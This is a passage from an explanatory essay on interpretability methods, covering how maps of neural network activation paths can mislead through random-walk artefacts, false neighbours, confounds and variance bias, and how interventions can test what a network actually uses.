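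The comparison with random walks makes that less remarkable. By the formula above, a long random walk with equal steps needs 61 components to reach 99 per cent. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 components on average and the matched walks 14.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real paths needed 82.8 and the matched walks 51.3, so this larger model's paths spread over more directions than the matched walks did.

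A random walk with the same step lengths as a network's path can still differ in how one step follows another. If the network's states zigzag, as those of the Llama models in Anderson's study did, the random walk will travel much farther from its start than they do. The researcher can instead match the autocorrelation, which measures how similar a unit's activation is to its own earlier values at each lag. One method breaks each unit's activation over time into waves, keeps the size of every wave, shifts each one by a random amount and adds them up again. The resulting artificial recording, called a surrogate, changes as gradually as the original, but its units vary together only by chance.

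Chance can produce much of this structure. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn economists in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* that slowly changing series can appear related when they aren't. If the first few components of the real recording hold much more variance than those of the surrogates, gradual change in separate units can't explain the difference.

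The random shifts used to make these surrogates have to differ from unit to unit, because using the same shifts for every unit preserves the covariance matrix, and with it the shares of variance that the researcher wants to test. The method also treats the recording as if its end joined its beginning, which is a poor assumption when the state has drifted far from where it began. Random walks are more suitable in that case.

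The same comparison helps with clusters. Any program that divides a gradual path into groups will tend to return blocks of consecutive moments, which are easy to mistake for phases of activity. Before treating these blocks as real, a researcher should check whether the gaps between them are wider than the gaps between blocks in the surrogates.

### Repeating the run

Repeated runs can be even more convincing if they all go on one map. Separate maps prove very little, because every random walk gives the same arch on its own map. On a joint map, independent walks go in different directions. If a hundred long walks start at the same point, each walk's first component is nearly at right angles to those of the others, and a three-dimensional joint map holds only about 2 per cent of the total variance.

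This helps to interpret the training maps of Mao and colleagues, whose first three dimensions accounted for 76 per cent of the "explained stress". The figure for a single random walk would be about 92 per cent, so a high value for one run would mean little. But their map combined thousands of configurations, and independent random walks wouldn't share the same three directions. Something must have made the networks follow similar routes, even if it was only their common starting point and the correct answers they were all trained to give.

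Tarasov and colleagues found the opposite when they started from the same vector and changed only the learning rate. Their runs reached equally good solutions that were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Each path was low-dimensional but the set of possible solutions was not, which a map of a single run couldn't have shown.

Whatever the null model, the full distance matrix is the best place to look for structure that gradual change doesn't explain. A researcher can average the distances at each lag and subtract that average from the distance between every pair of moments with the same lag. For the eight-unit example, this leaves zeros everywhere. In a real recording, a large negative value means that the network's states at two moments are much more alike than average for that lag, as they should be if the network has returned to an earlier state.

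### False neighbours

Two states are false neighbours if they are close on the map but far apart in activation space. The two moments that meet at the crossing in the fish-shaped curve are an example. In a random walk of 600 moments, they are 400 steps apart, and the distance between them is about 20 times the length of a single step. They share a point on the map because they differ only along components that the plot doesn't show, namely the first and the many beyond the third.

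The opposite error separates states that were close together. Classical maps of Euclidean distances don't have this error, but t-SNE, for instance, often breaks a continuous path into pieces. Avoiding both errors is usually impossible in three dimensions, so a researcher can choose a method according to which error would do more harm.

A simple argument about volume shows why. Suppose N states are all equally far apart, as unrelated patterns in a space with many dimensions nearly are. Enlarge or shrink their map until the two closest points are 1 apart, and draw a ball of diameter 1 around every point. The balls don't overlap. If the two most distant points are Δ apart, all the balls together form a shape no more than Δ + 1 across, and no shape of a given width has a greater volume than a single ball. Therefore

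$$N\le(\Delta+1)^3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta\ge\sqrt[3]{N}-1 .$$

With 80 states, some pair must be at least 3.3 times as far apart on the map as another pair, even though their original distances were equal. With 1,000 states the ratio is at least 9, and on a flat map, where the limit depends on the square root of the number of states instead of the cube root, it is more than 30. These limits apply to any mapping method.

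More dimensions solve the problem, but it can take a great many of them. SOCR's course covers the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that N points fit into m dimensions with every squared distance changed by at most a fraction ε. In a standard version, it is enough that

$$m\ge\frac{4\ln N}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the number of original dimensions. For 1,000 states and an error of 10 per cent, it gives about 5,900 dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compressed the ResNet's 25 million weights in this way, to 30,000 random combinations, before applying PCA. For the 1,500 steps in each stretch of training, the lemma guarantees that some such reduction changes no squared distance by more than about 4.5 per cent.

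The lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough, so it doesn't rule out a good map in three. States that lie on a flat sheet fit in two dimensions without error. The volume argument describes the other extreme, and most recordings fall between the two. A researcher can find where the map is unreliable by checking the original distances between each point and its nearest neighbours on the map. Drawing a line between each pair of neighbours that were originally far apart then shows readers which crossings and clusters to ignore.

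## What an accurate map still leaves unknown

If a map shows every distance exactly and gradual change doesn't explain its shape, a researcher can trust it to show which recorded states are alike. The researcher still has to find out how the network produced those states and whether the differences between them affect what the network does.

### Same distances, different mechanisms

Suppose every cat in a set of photographs sits on grass and every van stands on a road. One network recognises shapes and another only detects green. If both have an activation of 1 for the cats and −1 for the vans, their distance matrices and maps are identical. The networks would respond differently to a photograph of a van on grass.

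In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic case. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then ran 100 test images per class through it, recorded the activation patterns in a late layer, calculated the correlation distances between them, and took the median distance for each pair of classes.

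Next, the researchers added a single pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended only on the class. A search program chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated with the network's distances between classes. It tried random positions until the rank correlation passed 0.70, then adjusted them until the correlation passed 0.90. If the network put cats near dogs, the cat pixel would usually be near the dog pixel. For comparison, the researchers also made datasets in which the two sets of distances were unrelated or negatively correlated, and they trained more copies of VGG-16 on each version.

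| Pixel positions | Accuracy with pixel | Accuracy without pixel | Match with ordinary network, pixel present | Match with ordinary network, pixel absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the network's distances | Perfect | Near chance | Near ceiling | Low |
| Unrelated | Perfect | Near chance | Much lower | Low |
| Negatively correlated | Perfect | Near chance | Much lower | Low |

The match is the rank correlation between two networks' distance matrices, and the ceiling is roughly the match between two ordinarily trained networks. The ordinary network did not use the pixel, since it was equally accurate with and without it. The first row therefore compares a network that recognises objects with one that detects the pixel, and their distances are nearly the same.

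These matrices compared 50 images, the five most typical of each class. Any network that groups images by class will score fairly well on such a test, as Townsend's face networks did. But the networks in the other two rows also separated the classes perfectly and matched much less well, so the arrangement of the classes must have contributed to the closer match.

Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment without a search program, because confounds in real photographs don't come from one. They used six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies, and placed the pixels by hand to follow the category tree, with all the animate categories near one another and faces closer to faces than to bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched scans of the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary images. When the pixels were in random positions, the match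 was significantly worse. Colour or texture could have the same effect wherever it follows the category tree. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that this explains any published match between brains and networks, because someone would first have to find the confound.

Changing the distance measure doesn't settle the question. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms as the shared one, and that the method gives no way to decide which matters for recognising objects. A better approach is to choose inputs for which the rival explanations predict different distances, such as the van on grass.

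### Large differences and important ones

Distances between activation patterns depend most on the features that vary most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether those features also matter most. They trained small networks on two tasks that counted equally. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. One output gave the value of a single entry, and the other indicated whether the sum of four different entries was odd. The remaining entries were noise. After training, the networks did both tasks perfectly on new inputs.

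The last hidden layer nevertheless treated the two features very differently. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the easy feature's share of the variance at over 50 per cent and the hard one's at around 5. The effect on distances follows from these shares. If a feature divides the states into two equal groups and accounts for a share r of the total variance V, the average squared distances are

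$$\text{same group: }2V(1-r),\qquad \text{different groups: }2V(1+r).$$

With r = 0.5, states that differ in the easy feature are three times as far apart, in squared distance, as states that share it. For the hard feature, with r = 0.05, the ratio is only 1.11. An accurate map would therefore show two clear groups, and the network would seem to do one simple thing. The first two principal components showed this pattern. In one network, accuracy on the hard task stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four components, so even a three-dimensional map would have left out something the network needed for that task.

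Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks trained on the hard task first had a smaller gap, though the easy feature still dominated. The gap also arises partly because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different activation patterns, so the variation spreads over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard task first and also counted all the variation due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

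The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered the easy task, especially while performance on the hard task was improving fastest. This is a particular problem for maps of training, because a series of them could show the easy feature's two groups moving apart while the network was learning the hard task.

The variance a feature takes up also depends on how common it is and where it comes in the output. Features present in 10 per cent of examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the rarer feature would have only 36 per cent as much variance even if the examples with and without it were equally far apart. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features generally took up more variance when they were output earlier.

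Researchers can't simply correct for the bias, because it sometimes reverses. Image networks without residual connections favoured colour, the easiest feature, but residual networks trained on the same pictures favoured shape, the hardest. Giving all directions equal weight doesn't work either. The small network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect them, but equal weighting would count the others just as much.

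The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a simulation of a related problem, in which shared variation unrelated to the task obscured the task-relevant similarity.

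At the extreme, a system's activity may not resemble what it computes at all. Homomorphic encryption lets a program calculate with data while they stay encrypted. Every intermediate result is correct once decrypted, but the encrypted numbers are designed to reveal nothing. Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that such a mismatch is possible, and don't suggest that trained networks work this way. They note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may push networks towards simpler patterns.

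### Moving the state

To find out whether a network uses a difference on the map, a researcher has to change its state and watch the output. Suppose the map shows two regions, A and B. The researcher averages the full activation patterns in each, giving m_A and m_B, and adds a multiple α of the difference to the state h during a new run:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(m_B-m_A).$$

If the network uses this difference, its output should change towards what it normally produces in region B. A step of the same length in a random direction shouldn't have that effect, and outputs unrelated to the difference should stay the same.

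Swapping in a state from another moment is a second test, but swapping all of it can be uninformative. In Elman's network the hidden pattern is the complete state, so after a full swap the network must continue as it would have from the other moment. It is more useful to swap only the part that the map shows. If P projects onto the map's three directions, the state at moment s becomes

$$h_s'=h_s+P\,(h_t-h_s).$$

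If the network then behaves as it did after moment t, those directions contain the information needed for that behaviour. If its behaviour doesn't change, the important information is probably in the dimensions that the map omits.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann ran the first kind of test on one of their small networks. Adding the difference for the easy feature changed the easy answer for every test input and changed none of the hard answers. Adding the difference for the hard feature did the reverse, unless the step was extremely large. Changing the hard answer also took a smaller step. With variance shares of 50 and 5 per cent, the easy groups would be about 3.2 times as far apart as the hard ones, so the output was more sensitive to the difference that would look minor on a map. The researchers already knew both features, but someone who took directions only from the first two components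 would never have tested the hard one.

In a 2025 experiment, Hintze and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 12 units to remember three yes-or-no values. A two-dimensional PCA map of one network separated the eight possible combinations. The researchers ranked the units by how much information they carried about each value. Setting the highest-ranked units for a value to zero damaged the network's memory of that value more than its memory of the others. So the network was using the information visible on the map, but switching off units doesn't show whether the distances between the eight groups mattered.

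Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a case in which the geometry was misleading. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, then gave three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model a long list of these words, each next to the previous one on the grid. For each word, they averaged the model's states over a stretch of the list, then correlated the distances between these averages with the number of steps between the words on the grid. The correlation generally rose as the list grew, so a map of the averages would have looked increasingly like the grid.

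The models struggled to use the grid. In one task, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was about 40 per cent. When the researchers stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so difficulty in learning the rule can't fully explain the failure. Another task only required the models to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when they continued the list directly, but struggled when the list was in the user's message and their answer came a few tokens later, even though the grid was about equally clear in their states in both cases.

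Lepori and colleagues call these representations "largely inert". They inferred this from the models' answers without changing any states, so a direct test might still find some effect. They also found that the states for words in the examples reflected the grid less faithfully than the states for the same words in the list, so a map of them would have looked less like a grid. The original map was misleading partly because it used states recorded while the model read the list, and researchers who want to learn what a model uses to answer should record its states while it is answering.

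Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong push along one direction may overwhelm other causes and make that direction look like the only one that matters. The effect of a push can also depend on its timing, as it did in Gemma's conversations.

### Other inputs, other labels

Suppose a layer has one direction for brightness and another for the difference between cats and vans. A researcher who maps its responses to black cats and white cats will find two groups and label them "dark" and "light". A second researcher, who uses black cats and black vans, will label the groups "animal" and "vehicle". Both maps are accurate and come from the same layer.

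Dujmović and colleagues give a numerical example with two invented systems, one that compares inputs by the straight-line distance between them and one that compares them by angle. When clusters of inputs are centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), both systems separate the two groups. When the clusters are centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart, the first system still separates them, but the second cannot distinguish the centres, because they lie in the same direction from the origin. Whether the systems look alike therefore depends on which inputs the researcher tests.

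In language models too, the shape of the path depends on the kind of text. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that the paths of Gemma 2 models consistently became straighter in natural language and grid tasks, but did not do so consistently in few-shot learning (learning from a few examples in the prompt) and question answering. A researcher who had mapped only stories might have mistaken the straightening for a general property of the model.

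Groups on a map may also come from the inputs themselves. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar images tend to produce similar activation patterns even in networks with random weights, so two untrained networks can seem similar. In an example with 20 images, adjusting for how similar the images were lowered the similarity score for two untrained networks to 0.43, compared with 0.72 for two trained ones.

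Mapping the same inputs with an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a simple classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so we learn little about what training added by finding that feature in the trained network.

### The case for making maps anyway

The alternatives have similar weaknesses, and many require knowledge that nobody has yet. A classifier can find a feature only if someone has thought of it and labelled examples. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann had to know which four inputs determined the hard feature to measure everything their networks represented about it. Sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that separate activations into features, don't need labels. But they are trained to reduce the squared error in reconstructing the activations, so they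 too tend to capture features with high variance.

A distance matrix needs only the recorded activations, and an ordinary computer can calculate one quickly for a thousand moments. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that, once the analyst rescales the data so that noise is equal in every direction, the full matrix captures the information available along all directions, whereas a linear classifier uses only one. For plotting the matrix, Lin prefers stress-based scaling to PCA because stress-based scaling penalises placing distant states close together.

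Maps are most useful for finding events that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a language model's state jumps at turn 23 of a conversation, and at turn 40 returns close to where it was at turn 5. A researcher who tracks only honesty, politeness and topic will miss both events if they happen along other directions. The distance matrix can show them because it compares whole activation patterns, even if nobody has yet identified what changed.

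This kind of exploration has already led to testable comparisons. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of brain-imaging studies, describes how Edelman and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to map the brain's responses to objects. They found that the arrangement was close to the one derived from people's judgements of similarity. The judgements came from outside the scanner, so they were an independent check on the map.

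The most serious remaining danger is that researchers will test only the features that maps make visible. They would then keep confirming strong, simple features and never look for weak ones, a problem Lampinen and colleagues call a "streetlight effect". They propose starting from behaviour as well, by working out everything the network does and checking which parts of that behaviour each known direction controls. In the network with two tasks, moving the state along the obvious direction never changes the odd-or-even answers. A researcher who checked both outputs would know the layer contained something the map had not made visible.
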